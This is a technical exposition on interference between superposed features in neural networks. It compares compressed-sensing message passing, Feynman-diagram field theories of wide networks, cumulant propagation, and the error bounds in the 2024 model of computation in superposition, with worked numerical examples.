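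The choice of overall factor changes a readout's squared error but not how easy it is to tell a present feature from an absent one. For a tight frame and features that vary independently about zero with equal variance, Shi and colleagues calculate that reading each feature along its own direction gives m/d times the squared error of the best linear readout. In this example m/d is ten, and the best readout is the original one divided by ten. Its errors are smaller because it shrinks everything, including the signal.

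A longer chain of linear steps could not do better either, because the chain and the reading that follows it together form a linear readout. Borobia and colleagues prove a lower bound on the root-mean-square error of any linear readout that returns a feature's own value at full strength. With the numbers used here, that bound is 0.095.

### A threshold between the readings

The first reading has a total squared error of about 100, because almost 10,000 absent features each read as roughly ±0.1. Answering 0 for every feature would give an error of only 10, the sum of the squares of the ten true values. But the readings for absent features are far below 1/2 and those for present features are far above it, so a threshold at 1/2 can separate them almost perfectly.

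Suppose a gate is added between the two readings that passes any reading above 1/2 and replaces the rest with 0. If the gate makes no mistakes, only active features are written back, so every returning path must go through one of them. For an active feature, nine such paths remain, and together they contribute about 0.009, or roughly s/d. The gate therefore makes the loop about a thousand times smaller.

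But the gate doesn't correct the active readings. If an active feature reads as 1.1, the network writes 1.1 back, and the second reading adds the same interference again, giving about 1.2. A step function that outputs exactly 1 for anything above 1/2 prevents this by restoring the original activations, and no loop remains unless some reading falls on the wrong side of 1/2. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a one-layer network that cleans up 0-or-1 features in a similar way.

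Engineers use the same picture in compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than entries. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) describes the interference as noise that each entry receives from all the other "weakly interacting" ones. The paper models this noise as Gaussian, with variance s/d for 0-or-1 entries. A threshold sets the absent entries to zero. The algorithm then subtracts its estimate's contribution from the measurements, so the next round of interference comes only from the remaining errors.

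Simply repeating these steps works badly because of the loop. Part of each entry's value returns to it through the other entries, so the noise is not independent of the signal. Donoho and colleagues add a term equal to the previous round's unexplained remainder, multiplied by m/d times the fraction of entries that pass the threshold. When s of the m entries pass, that factor is (m/d)(s/m) = s/d, the size of the loop after the gate. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) explains that the term cancels the correlation between the current estimate and the measurement directions, leaving the true signal plus independent Gaussian noise.

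At s/d = 0.01 one could ignore the correction, but less sparse problems need it. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2010) reports simulations with 8,000 entries, 1,600 measurements and between 800 and 1,800 nonzero entries, so s/d runs from 0.5 to above 1. The corrected algorithm was at least ten times faster, and its readings were close to Gaussian around the correct value. The uncorrected readings had the wrong mean and were not Gaussian. A proof for random Gaussian measurements shows that, in the limit of large problems, the corrected algorithm turns one coupled problem into a separate problem for each entry, with interference appearing only as extra noise. This is a strong precedent for the field-theory proposal, although it concerns an algorithm with known random directions and not a trained network.

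### Counting false activations

If the noise is Gaussian, its size determines the expected number of mistakes. With s = 10, the threshold of 1/2 is five standard deviations away, so each absent feature crosses it with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Across 9,990 absent features, that gives about 0.003 false activations per input. With s = 40, the typical error is 0.2 and the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations away. The probability rises to 0.0062, and about 60 absent features read as present.

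So four times as many active features produce about twenty thousand times as many false activations. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the width at which this change happens for random Gaussian directions. For a cut at exactly 1/2, its formula for large systems requires a width of about 8s ln(m − s) to read every feature correctly. That is 737 for s = 10 and 2,946 for s = 40, so a layer of width 1,000 is wide enough for s = 10 but much too narrow for s = 40.

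Absent features greatly outnumber active ones, so Li and colleagues place the optimal cut above 1/2. With s = 40, raising the cut to 0.65 reduces the false activations to about 6 but misses one or two active features.

False activations in one reading also cause more in the next. Suppose that with s = 40 the step writes its roughly 60 false features back along with the 40 real ones. If the false features were a random sample, the same Gaussian estimate would give about 580 false activations in the second reading. But they were selected because their directions overlap with the current activations, so writing them back reinforces the pattern that triggered them. Including this correlation raises the estimate to about 1,300.

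All these figures describe random inputs. Borobia and colleagues also prove that the cut is correct for every possible input if s times the largest overlap is below 1/2. The largest overlap among the 50 million pairs in the example is about 0.18, so this guarantee covers at most two active features. Their probabilistic guarantee covers many more, but it averages over the directions as well as the inputs. They note that a version for one fixed set of directions needs extra conditions, which a trained network may not satisfy.

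### Sparser means smaller but less Gaussian

Excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance, is a standard check on the Gaussian assumption. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive when large values are more common than they would be under a Gaussian.

Suppose that each feature is active independently with probability s/m, so that s is now the average number of active features. Feature j contributes about (s/m)gᵢⱼ⁴ to the fourth cumulant, and gᵢⱼ⁴ averages 3/d². Cumulants of independent contributions add, so the total over m features is 3s/d². Dividing by the squared variance, (s/d)², gives an excess kurtosis of 3/s, which is 0.075 for s = 40, 0.3 for s = 10 and 0.6 for s = 5. As features become sparser, the interference gets smaller but its distribution moves further from a Gaussian.

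The whole effect comes from variation in the number of active features. Li and colleagues show that, for Gaussian directions and a given activation vector, the readings of absent features are exactly Gaussian with the same variance, which is the squared length of that vector divided by d. The squared length is close to the number of active features. If exactly ten features are active on every input, the excess kurtosis is almost zero and the estimate of 0.003 holds. When the number varies, the interference is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians.

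Even an excess kurtosis of 0.3 greatly increases the probability of exceeding five standard deviations. The standard first correction to the probability of exceeding z standard deviations is (κ/24)(z³ − 3z) times the Gaussian density at z, where κ is the excess kurtosis. Because of the cubic factor, this correction grows quickly relative to the Gaussian estimate as z increases. The table gives the expected number of false activations per input. The last column averages the Gaussian result over the actual distribution of the number of active features.

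| Average number active | Gaussian estimate | With first kurtosis correction | With varying number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |

At s = 40 the correction is small and accurate. At s = 10 it is seven times the estimate it corrects and still leaves the answer too low by more than half. The next correction is even larger, although it happens to bring the total to 0.058. At s = 5 the corrected value is about a thousand times too small. The expansion therefore gets worse as features get sparser, even though the interference gets weaker.

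The errors also cluster. At s = 10, about three-quarters of the expected false activations come from the one input in twelve with 15 or more active features. An input with 25 active features produces about eight false activations. Li and colleagues give an extreme example from a related task, computing whether both features in each pair are active. They simulated 1,024 active features out of an astronomically large number. All 4,096 random draws were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. A diagram calculates this kind of average, which can be far from the error count in almost every input anyone would see.

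### What a series in s/d leaves out

In the model with a threshold, the natural small parameter is s/d. The variance of the interference is s/d and the loop through active features is about s/d, so we can calculate both with diagrams. But false activations depend on the probability that Gaussian noise of variance s/d exceeds 1/2, which shrinks roughly like exp(−d/(8s)). As s/d goes to zero, this falls faster than any power of s/d, so every coefficient in its power series is zero. Physicists call such effects non-perturbative. A calculation to any order would give no false activations, which is nearly right for s = 10 but misses about 60 for s = 40.

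A smooth nonlinearity would be easier, because one can expand it around the noiseless reading and attach a diagram to each term. A hard step is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its expansion has only a constant term. For a network that relies on thresholds to clean up interference, diagrams are therefore useful up to the threshold. They organise the linear paths, show which loops only rescale the signal, and give the variance and the first few cumulants of the noise. Finding the chance that a reading crosses the threshold requires a separate calculation of the distribution's tail, which in a sparse network must include the variation in the number of active features.

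## Feynman diagrams for wide networks

Physicists have published complete Feynman-diagram calculations for neural networks, with a field, a propagator, couplings and predictions that they checked against simulations. These calculations describe how a network's outputs or neurons vary when its weights are random, and their small parameter comes from the network's width. A theory of interference would have to meet the same standard, but none of these calculations uses features as the field.

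### From a wide network to a field

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, studied networks with one hidden layer of d neurons. Greenspan and colleagues later took their example of an action from this work. For an input x, the output is

f(x) = W₁a₁(x) + … + W_d a_d(x) + b,

where aⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, the output weights Wⱼ are independent with variance 1/d, and b is a random bias. If we draw many such networks, the output for x varies from one to the next. Because it is a sum of many independent terms, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as d grows, and so does the joint distribution of the outputs for several inputs. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the average of f(x)f(x′) over networks.

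The output corresponds to the field and the kernel to the propagator, so in an infinitely wide network the pairing rule gives the average of any product of outputs. For four inputs, the average is K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃, where K₁₂ means K(x₁, x₂).

At finite width the pairing rule leaves something out. Each term in the output has a size of about 1/√d, so its fourth cumulant is about 1/d², and d independent terms add up to about 1/d. The same argument gives 1/d² for the sixth cumulant. Halverson and colleagues account for these with two extra terms in the action, whose coefficients λ and κ shrink at the same rates:

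S = S_G + ∫ [λf(y)⁴ + κf(y)⁶] dy.

Here S_G is quadratic and the integral runs over every possible input y. Odd powers of f drop out because f and −f are equally likely when the weights are centred on zero. Halverson and colleagues assumed that the extra terms are the simplest local ones the symmetry allows, then measured λ in simulations. A local term multiplies outputs for the same input.

### The first correction

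The rules for calculating an average of several outputs are:

1. Draw a point with one loose end for each output.
2. For each power of λ, add a vertex with four loose ends. For each power of κ, add one with six.
3. Join the loose ends in pairs in every possible way.
4. Write K(u, v) for a line from u to v and −λ or −κ for a vertex, and integrate each vertex over all inputs.
5. Discard any drawing that has a piece unconnected to the output points. These pieces cancel when one normalises the distribution.
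6. Discard any drawing in which a vertex only corrects a single line.

The last rule is unusual. In the networks Halverson and colleagues studied, K is the exact covariance at every width, so each line already includes its own corrections.

For the average of four outputs to first order in λ, there are four points and one vertex, which have eight loose ends between them. The 105 pairings split into 9, 72 and 24, just as they did for two vertices in the quartic example. In the 9, the vertex closes on itself and touches no output, so rule 5 removes them. In the 72, two outputs join directly and the other two join through the vertex, which also has a loop. Rule 6 removes these. In the remaining 24, each output connects to one leg of the vertex. The result is

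K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃ − 24λ ∫ K(x₁, y)K(x₂, y)K(x₃, y)K(x₄, y) dy.

The lines that end at the vertex use the kernel without the bias, because the bias is Gaussian at any width.

One of the three networks in the experiments, Gauss-net, has an activation function designed to give a simple kernel. When the input is a single number, the kernel is 1 + exp(−(x − x′)²/2), where the 1 comes from the bias. For four inputs close to zero, the kernel is about 2 for every pair, so the three pairings give a Gaussian value of 3 × 2² = 12. The integral in the correction is about 1.25. Halverson and colleagues fitted a coupling of 0.0046, so the correction is 24 × 0.0046 × 1.25, or about 0.14, which is just over 1% of the Gaussian value.

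The correction increases the average, so λ is negative in the formula above. (The fitted values are listed as positive because the fit defines the correction with a plus sign.) λ has to be negative for any network of this type with a constant coupling, because the fourth cumulant of the output for a single input is 3/d times the variance of aⱼ² across random neurons, and a variance can't be negative. But with a negative λ, exp(−λf⁴) grows faster at large f than the Gaussian shrinks, so the quartic action alone doesn't define a probability distribution. Unlike in the single-variable quartic example, the series therefore has no exact average to approximate unless a higher term, such as κf⁶ with a positive κ, dominates at large f. The first correction is still a valid way to match a measured moment.

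### What the simulations tested

Halverson and colleagues sampled ten million untrained networks at each of ten widths d between 2 and 1,000, for each of three activation functions. The pairing rule's errors for four and six outputs fell in proportion to 1/d until they were indistinguishable from sampling noise.

They then measured λ from averages of four outputs and used it to predict averages of six. One can check this test by hand for ReLU-net, which has no biases and received only positive inputs. At width 20, the pairing rule gives 54% of the true average of six outputs. Adding the diagrams with one λ vertex brings this to 94%, and the missing 6% is of order 1/d², the order at which κ would enter. In the simulations, the corrected prediction was an excellent match for Gauss-net at width 1,000. It was also a good approximation at width only 5 for Erf-net, whose activation function is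 the S-shaped error function.

In a second test, they fitted the coupling on one set of inputs and used it to predict the correction for four outputs on another set. The table gives the average error of these predictions. Predicting no correction would give an error of 100%.

| Network | Constant λ | λ varies with the input | Non-local term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 0.0145% | 0.0144% | 0.0156% |
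| ReLU-net | 0.0035% | 0.0013% | 0.0012% |
| Erf-net | 0.030% | 0.0042% | 0.037% |

These errors are tiny, but the test is easier than it looks. The inputs for Gauss-net and Erf-net are all within 0.02 of one another, while the Gauss-net kernel only changes noticeably over distances of about 1. The correction is therefore almost the same for every combination of inputs. For ReLU-net, the output for any positive x is x times the output for 1, so the formula depends on the inputs in the right way whatever the value of λ. Halverson and colleagues say they chose inputs for which local terms work well, and that these terms may fail for other inputs. The prediction for six outputs is better evidence, because the coupling was measured on one quantity and then used to predict another.

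ReLU-net also shows what a regulator does in this theory. For positive inputs its kernel is xx′/2, which keeps growing, so the integral over y diverges. If we exclude inputs larger than a cutoff Λ, the integral is proportional to Λ⁵. Doubling the cutoff makes the integral 32 times larger, so λ must become 32 times smaller to keep the prediction unchanged. Halverson and colleagues derived such rules and confirmed them in simulations. They compare the cutoff to ignoring extremely bright or dark pixels in an image. The cutoff answers the field theorist's question about the regulator for a theory of outputs, but it ranks inputs by size and doesn't help to rank features.

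### Cactus diagrams

In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) derived the action from the network's governing equations, so they didn't have to guess the interactions or fit couplings. Their fields are the neurons' states at each time step of a recurrent network, or at each layer of a feedforward one. The weights are random with variance σ²/d, and each neuron's state decays at a rate γ.

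They calculated how strongly a neuron's state correlates with its own later state. In their diagrams, each loop comes with a pair of vertices that together contribute a factor of σ²/d. The loop can represent any of the d neurons, so summing over them multiplies this factor by d and leaves σ², which doesn't depend on the width. A diagram with n such loops contributes a factor of σ²ⁿ. There are infinitely many of these diagrams, and making the network wider doesn't suppress any of them. Physicists call them cactus diagrams because the loops grow out of one another like the segments of a cactus.

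One therefore has to add them all up. In a linear network they form a geometric series, whose ratio is σ²/γ² for slow fluctuations. With γ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while stopping after the first loop would give 1.5. With σ² = 0.9, the sum is 10, while the first loop would bring it only to 1.9. The series diverges at σ² = 1, which is also the boundary between networks in which signals die out and those in which they become chaotic, the "edge of chaos" of the title.

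The loop of size m/d in the small model of interference grew large for the same reason. Its value was about 10, so a series of repeated linear readings would diverge.

Grosvenor and Jefferson's use of the cactus sum seems to count the same paths twice. Suppose outside noise drives every neuron in a very wide linear network with γ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, and that without any connections it would produce slow fluctuations with a strength of 1. Each pass through the weights multiplies the average strength by 0.5, and signals that have made different numbers of passes add with random relative signs, so the total strength is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Grosvenor and Jefferson take their propagator from mean-field theory, which already includes the effect of the weights and gives 2 in this case. They then multiply it by the cactus sum and get 4. They conclude that mean-field theory is inexact even at infinite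 width, but the direct calculation doesn't support this for linear networks. The whole series must be included either in the propagator at the start or in the corrections afterwards.

For nonlinear networks, Grosvenor and Jefferson replace tanh(h) with h − h³/3. The cubic term lets new cacti branch off existing ones, and they sum the resulting diagrams with a recursion. The hard threshold in the small model of interference can't be replaced in this way.

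### Depth divided by width

The first diagrams that depend on width look like cacti with one extra cap, and Grosvenor and Jefferson call them mushrooms. The cap adds a pair of vertices but no free choice of neuron, so a factor of 1/d remains. It also leaves one time free, and summing over that time gives a factor of T, the depth of the network. The correction is therefore proportional to T/d. It changes how far signals travel through the network, but Grosvenor and Jefferson found that it doesn't move the edge of chaos. They advise scepticism about this finding because the expansion breaks down there.

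A deep linear network is a simpler example of why depth matters. With independent Gaussian weights, each layer of width d multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/d, and these fluctuations build up over layers. In the first layer, a neuron's input is exactly Gaussian across random draws of the weights, and every further layer adds about 6/d to its excess kurtosis. After 50 layers of width 1,000, the excess kurtosis is about 0.3. The expansion is only useful if the network is much wider than it is deep.

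The build-up depends on how the weights are drawn. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026) replaces the independent weights with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The excess kurtosis in a linear network then stays at about −6/d at any depth. In the paper's formula, the fourth cumulant in each layer consists of a part passed on from the previous layer and a new part. For a single input, the new part is proportional to ⟨a⁴⟩ − 3⟨a²⟩² with orthogonal weights and to ⟨a⁴⟩ − ⟨a²⟩² with independent ones, where a is the neuron's activation and ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average. A linear neuron with variance 1 has ⟨a⁴⟩ = 3, so the difference is 3 − 3 = 0 for orthogonal weights and 3 − 1 = 2 for independent ones.

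Nonlinear networks don't preserve length, so the result for them is less obvious. Earlier simulations suggested that the corrections level off with depth if the weights are orthogonal. Guillen and Gerken derive this for networks with tanh activations, and their numerical solutions agree closely with simulated networks. This may explain why networks with orthogonal starting weights often train better.

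The weights in an orthogonal matrix depend on one another, so the pairing rule doesn't hold for them. Guillen and Gerken therefore extend an existing set of diagrams for independent weights with a new kind of propagator and a label they call orthogonality charge. They prove that the extended rules are complete to every order in 1/width, although most of their explicit calculations stop at first order.

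The diagrams also apply to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel can be used to calculate the first finite-width correction to how a network trains. This brings the diagrams closer to describing learning than the work of 2020 and 2021 did, but the averages are still over a network's random weights before training.

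### Cumulant propagation

Alignment researchers developed a related method while studying how to make heuristic arguments precise. In such an argument, one treats quantities as independent until someone points out a reason why they are not, and then corrects the estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, includes the example of cumulant propagation, which estimates the average output of a circuit of additions and multiplications with Gaussian inputs. It tracks the joint cumulants of the quantities in the circuit. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third is the part of a three-way relationship that the means and covariances do not explain. Physicists call these cumulants connected correlations and compute them with connected diagrams.

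Multiplication is the difficult step. For a product of two quantities x and y, the standard identity is

average of xy = (average of x)(average of y) + cov(x, y).

Presuming independence means keeping only the first term, and the covariance is the correction. If the circuit later multiplies xy by a third quantity z, one also needs

cov(xy, z) = (average of x) cov(y, z) + (average of y) cov(x, z) + C(x, y, z),

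where C is the third joint cumulant. A covariance after the multiplication thus depends on a third cumulant before it. Over many multiplications the required order keeps rising, so a practical method has to set all cumulants above some order to zero.

A circuit can compute x⁸ by squaring a standard Gaussian x three times. The exact average of x⁸ is 105, the same as the number of pairings counted earlier. After the first squaring, x² has mean 1 and variance 2. If we ignore cumulants above the second, x⁴ has mean 1 + 2 = 3 and variance 16, and the estimate for x⁸ is 3² + 16 = 25. Keeping third cumulants includes more of the pairings and gives 57, and keeping fourth cumulants as well includes all of them and gives exactly 105.

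*Formalizing the presumption of independence* presents cumulant propagation as a simple starting point and concludes that it is inadequate as a general estimator. Sparse features pose a specific problem because, wherever we truncate, we discard cumulants about as large as the ones we keep. For example, if a feature is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its first four cumulants are 0.001, 0.000999, 0.000997 and 0.000993. If three such features always appear together and a circuit multiplies them, the average of the product is 0.001, but an estimate from means and covariances gives 0.000003, which is more than 300 times too small.

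### Why the results do not carry over to features

| | Field | What is small | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halverson and colleagues | outputs | 1/width | random |
| Grosvenor and Jefferson | neurons | depth/width | random |
| Guillen and Gerken | neurons, tangent kernel | 1/width | random, orthogonal |
| Cumulant propagation | any quantity in a circuit | cumulants above the cutoff | fixed |
| Interference between features | errors in readings | depends on overlaps and sparsity | trained |

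The solvable model behind the first three rows is a poor starting point for studying learned features. Grosvenor and Jefferson point out that the representations inside an infinitely wide network of this kind do not change during gradient-based training. The corrections would therefore have to produce all of the learned features and the overlaps between them. Mean-field theories of trained networks start from a different model. Halverson and colleagues expect their method to work for trained networks too, but only those that remain close to a Gaussian process.

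The two problems also approach a Gaussian for different reasons. An output is nearly Gaussian because it sums contributions from d neurons. In ReLU-net its excess kurtosis is 15/d, which is 0.015 at width 1,000 and a thousand times smaller at width 1,000,000. Interference is nearly Gaussian only if many features are active at once. In the small model, with s = 10 active features on average, its excess kurtosis was 3/s = 0.3. Widening the layer from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would divide the interference's variance by a thousand but leave its excess kurtosis at 0.3.

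An expansion in 1/width doesn't include the number of features or their directions. One layer of width 1,000 might store 1,000 features on perpendicular axes, while another of the same width stores 10,000 in superposition. Both layers have the same 1/width, but only the second has interference.

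## Error terms in the 2024 model of computation in superposition

In 2024, before the field-theory proposal, Vaintrob co-wrote *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* with Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and Lawrence Chan. This paper does include the number of features and their directions. It constructs networks that compute with features in superposition and bounds the interference at each step. The bounds come from concentration inequalities, which limit how likely a sum of random terms is to be far from its mean, and not from Feynman diagrams or a perturbation series. Most of the error terms still have a counterpart in an expansion, so the two methods can be compared term by term.

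### The task

Every feature is either 0 or 1, and at most s of the m features are active on any input. The task, which Hänni and colleagues call universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious network uses one neuron for each pair (k, l), with output ReLU(fₖ + fₗ − 1), so it needs 499,500 neurons for a thousand features.

A smaller network can share neurons among pairs, as long as a later layer can still read each answer. Hänni and colleagues therefore require each pair to have a readout vector whose inner product with the activations is within ε of the correct answer on every permitted input. They call this an ε-linear representation. This is stricter than the criterion in the 2022 toy models, which minimised error averaged over inputs.

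A looser criterion would require only a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The paper argues that one layer may be unable to combine such features, but its example of "x > 0" and "y > 0" on a square does not show this. A single ReLU layer can compute (x + y − |x − y|)/2, which is the smaller of x and y and is positive exactly when both are. Small margins are still a problem. If the readings for present and absent features differ by only 0.001, an error of 0.01 elsewhere in the network can obscure the difference. The ε criterion avoids this by keeping readings close to 1 for present features and close to 0 for absent ones.

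### Sharing neurons between pairs

Suppose first that each feature arrives on its own dimension, so the inputs do not interfere. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each feature to each of d neurons with probability p, using a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron connected to N active features then outputs N − 1, or 0 if N = 0, so it fires only when at least two of its features are active.
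3. To read the AND of features k and l, average the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

For example, take m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and s = 4 active features. Each pair shares about p²d = 25 neurons, so 10,000 neurons serve half a million pairs. Errors come from other active features that happen to connect to the same neurons. The table gives the average reading for each kind of pair and the limit the paper's argument would put on the error.

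| Pair | Correct | Average reading | Leading error | Paper's limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1.10 | (s − 2)p | same form as next row |
| One active | 0 | 0.15 | (s − 1)p | 0.30 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0.015 | s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0.06 |

If one of the pair is active, a single extra feature is enough to make a shared neuron fire, so the error is proportional to p. If neither is active, two other features have to be active at the same neuron, so the error is proportional to p². The paper's limits are larger because they assume that every affected neuron has its largest possible output.

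These are averages, and with only 25 shared neurons, some pairs have much larger errors. Hänni and colleagues need every pair to be accurate at once, so they set p = log²m/√d. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons, which grows slowly with m and is rarely far from its mean. A third feature connects to a fraction p of these shared neurons, and this fraction shrinks as d grows. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a width of about log⁸m/ε² is enough when s is fixed.

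For large enough m this is far smaller than the number of pairs, but for smaller m the logarithms can make it larger. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. At ε = 0.1 the formula then gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, which is five times the number of pairs and more than the obvious network would need.

### Random weights also work

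Hänni and colleagues show that well-chosen readouts can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias, so the connections don't need to be designed. The readout for the pair (k, l) adds the activations of neurons whose weights from k and l have the same sign, subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

By symmetry, the readout averages to zero unless features k and l are both active. If k is absent, its weights have no effect on the neurons, but their signs still appear in the readout, so each neuron is as likely to count positively as negatively. The same is true if l is absent. When both are active, the signs in the readout correlate with the activations, because two weights with the same sign push a neuron further from zero and the ReLU turns this into a higher average output.

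A physicist could find the size of the signal by expanding the average of ReLU(x + y + z) in powers of x and y, where x and y are the contributions of k and l to a neuron and z is the contribution of all the other active features. The readout removes every term that does not contain odd powers of both x and y, so the leading term is proportional to xy. For large s, the signal is about 0.25/√s. The noise from the other features is about √(s/2) per neuron, and averaging over d neurons reduces it by a factor of √d. With s = 10, the typical error is about 27/√d after the signal is rescaled to 1, so an error of 0.1 requires roughly 70,000 neurons.

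The signal depends on the length of the input vector, and therefore on how many features are active. If that number varies, the readout has the wrong scale on some inputs. Hänni and colleagues address this with a two-layer network that gives all inputs nearly the same length by adding a random vector of the right size. Variation in the number of active features caused a similar problem in the small model of interference.

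A probe can read an AND from a random layer even if the network doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues therefore caution that a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the AND. Whether training finds designed solutions is a separate question.

### Where m^(2/3) comes from

In a deep network, most layers receive features that are already in superposition. The construction therefore connects each neuron to readings of its features instead of their true values. If a neuron should receive features 3, 8 and 20, its weight vector is the sum of those three features' directions.

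Each reading brings some interference with it. With p at about 1/√d, a neuron reads about m/√d features. For random directions and a fixed number of active features, each reading is off by about 1/√d. The errors have random signs, so together they add up to about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = m^(1/2)/d^(3/4).

The error is small only if d is much larger than m^(2/3), which matches the width in the paper's abstract up to powers of log m. Adler and Shavit give a later construction that needs fewer neurons in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), and say the earlier one has an unspecified number of logarithmic factors.

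The paper's theorem about a single layer gives a different width, about √m/ε². Its proof sketch assumes that every neuron receives nearly the same input as it would without superposition. But at d = √m, the estimate above gives an error of d^(1/4) per neuron, which grows with d. The argument therefore supports a width of m^(2/3), although it does not show that a single layer must be that wide. According to the result for random weights, a single layer can represent the ANDs of m features when m is any fixed power of d, because the readout averages the noise away over many neurons. The m^(2/3) limit matters when each neuron has to be correct on its own, as in the error-correction layer.

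All these results assume 0-or-1 features and nearly perpendicular directions, and they describe the limit of large m. In the single-layer theorems, s stays fixed as m grows.

### The sum of reading errors

The error-correction layer takes a noisy encoding of the features and returns a cleaner one. It reads each feature, writes the reading to a random set of neurons with random signs, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number.

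The paper writes x for the incoming activation vector and φₖ for the direction of feature k (earlier wₖ). Let σ(i,k) be the sign, +1 or −1, with which feature k is written to neuron i. The total error that reaches neuron i before rounding is

Eᵢ(x) = Σ σ(i,k) x·φₖ,

where the sum runs over the features connected to neuron i. In this formula x·φₖ has to mean only the error in the reading, so for an active feature one first subtracts 1.

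The typical size of Eᵢ can be found from its square, which is a sum over pairs of features k and k′, with each term multiplied by σ(i,k)σ(i,k′). When k and k′ differ, this product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the term averages to zero. That leaves only the terms where k = k′, for which the product is always 1. With n connected features and reading errors of size ε, Eᵢ² is therefore nε² on average, and Eᵢ is typically about ε√n. If all the signs matched those of the errors, Eᵢ would be nε.

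Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron with probability 1/√(ds), so n is about m/√(ds). In a layer with a million neurons and two million stored features, four of them active, each feature writes to about 500 neurons and each neuron receives about 1,000 features. The typical reading error is √(s/d) = 0.002. With random signs, Eᵢ is about 0.06. If every term had the same sign, it would be 2.

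Without errors, every neuron would hold a whole number, the sum of the signs of the active features connected to it. A staircase function built from ReLUs rounds anything within 1/3 of a whole number between −2 and 2 to that whole number, so it removes the incoming error completely as long as |Eᵢ| < 1/3. The step function in the small model worked the same way, but it acted on each feature's reading. Here the rounding acts on neurons that many features share, so the layer doesn't need one neuron per feature.

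### Collisions

Rounding can also make a correct value wrong. The staircase stops at ±2, so if three active features write to the same neuron with the same sign, the staircase turns 3 into 2. Hänni and colleagues call this a collision, and it can happen even if every incoming reading is exact.

The number of active features connected to a given neuron is, on average,

s × 1/√(ds) = √(s/d).

The chance of finding three there is about the cube of this number, (s/d)^(3/2), ignoring constant factors. Multiplying by d neurons gives about s^(3/2)/d^(1/2) collisions. To bound their effect on one reading, the paper allows for all of them to fall among the neurons of the same feature. The total is then at most about 1, up to logarithms, if

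s^(3/2)/d^(1/2) < 1, or equivalently s < d^(1/3).

For a million neurons, this allows up to 100 active features. Each reading averages over √(d/s) neurons, and dividing by that number leaves a collision error of at most about √(s/d).

The condition on s is probably much stricter than necessary. With a million neurons and 1,000 active features, the formula gives 32 collisions, or neurons with three or more active features. Each feature writes to only about 32 neurons, so if all the collisions fell on one feature, its reading would be useless. But the formula leaves out a factor of 1/6, so the expected number of collisions is only about 5 in the whole layer. Any particular neuron of an active feature has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having a collision, so the feature has 0.016 such neurons on average. Counting collisions separately for each feature would therefore give a small error even for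 s well above d^(1/3), and the same kind of concentration inequality could turn this count into a bound.

### What the correction layer guarantees

After rounding, one reads a feature by multiplying each of its neurons by the corresponding sign and averaging the results. If the feature is active, nearly all of its neurons contribute 1. If it is inactive, only the neurons it shares with active features contribute. The connection probability makes the expected number of these overlaps exactly 1, whatever s and d are. The error in the example is therefore about one neuron in 500, or 0.002.

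In the paper's theorem, the incoming reading errors must be smaller than

ε < K d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)),

where K depends only on logarithms. The outgoing errors are then at most of order log(d)·√(s/d). (Requiring Eᵢ to be small would by itself allow an ε larger by a factor of √s, so the stated condition leaves some room.) The outgoing error does not depend on the incoming one. As long as the incoming errors stay below the limit, the layer resets them to the same level every time.

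In the example, the errors are 0.002 both before and after the layer, so using the layer once gains nothing. Its benefit is that it stops errors from growing from layer to layer. Keeping Eᵢ at 0.06 with four active features requires m to be no more than about 0.002 × d^(1.5). This limit is two million features for d = 1,000,000, as in the example, but only 250,000 for d = 250,000, so there is no superposition. The proof requires every neuron to be rounded correctly, but a real network could tolerate a few wrongly rounded neurons, since each reading averages over hundreds, and might manage with a smaller width.

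### Deep circuits

A Boolean circuit is a sequence of layers of logical gates. A network that can read features and their ANDs can also read the other two-input gates, because "k or l" equals fₖ + fₗ − fₖfₗ and "exactly one of k and l" equals fₖ + fₗ − 2fₖfₗ.

For a circuit with m values in each layer, the network computes about m chosen ANDs out of the m²/2 possible ones, and gives each chosen pair its own random set of neurons. A feature in many pairs would write to many neurons and interfere with everything else, so Hänni and colleagues split the chosen pairs into groups in which the load is more even. Up to about s² pairs can be active at once, so the errors after this layer are of order s/√d instead of √(s/d).

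A correction layer follows each AND layer. It needs incoming errors below roughly d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)), and for fixed s the AND layer delivers errors of about 1/√d. The two fit together if

1/√d < d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), or m < d^(3/2).

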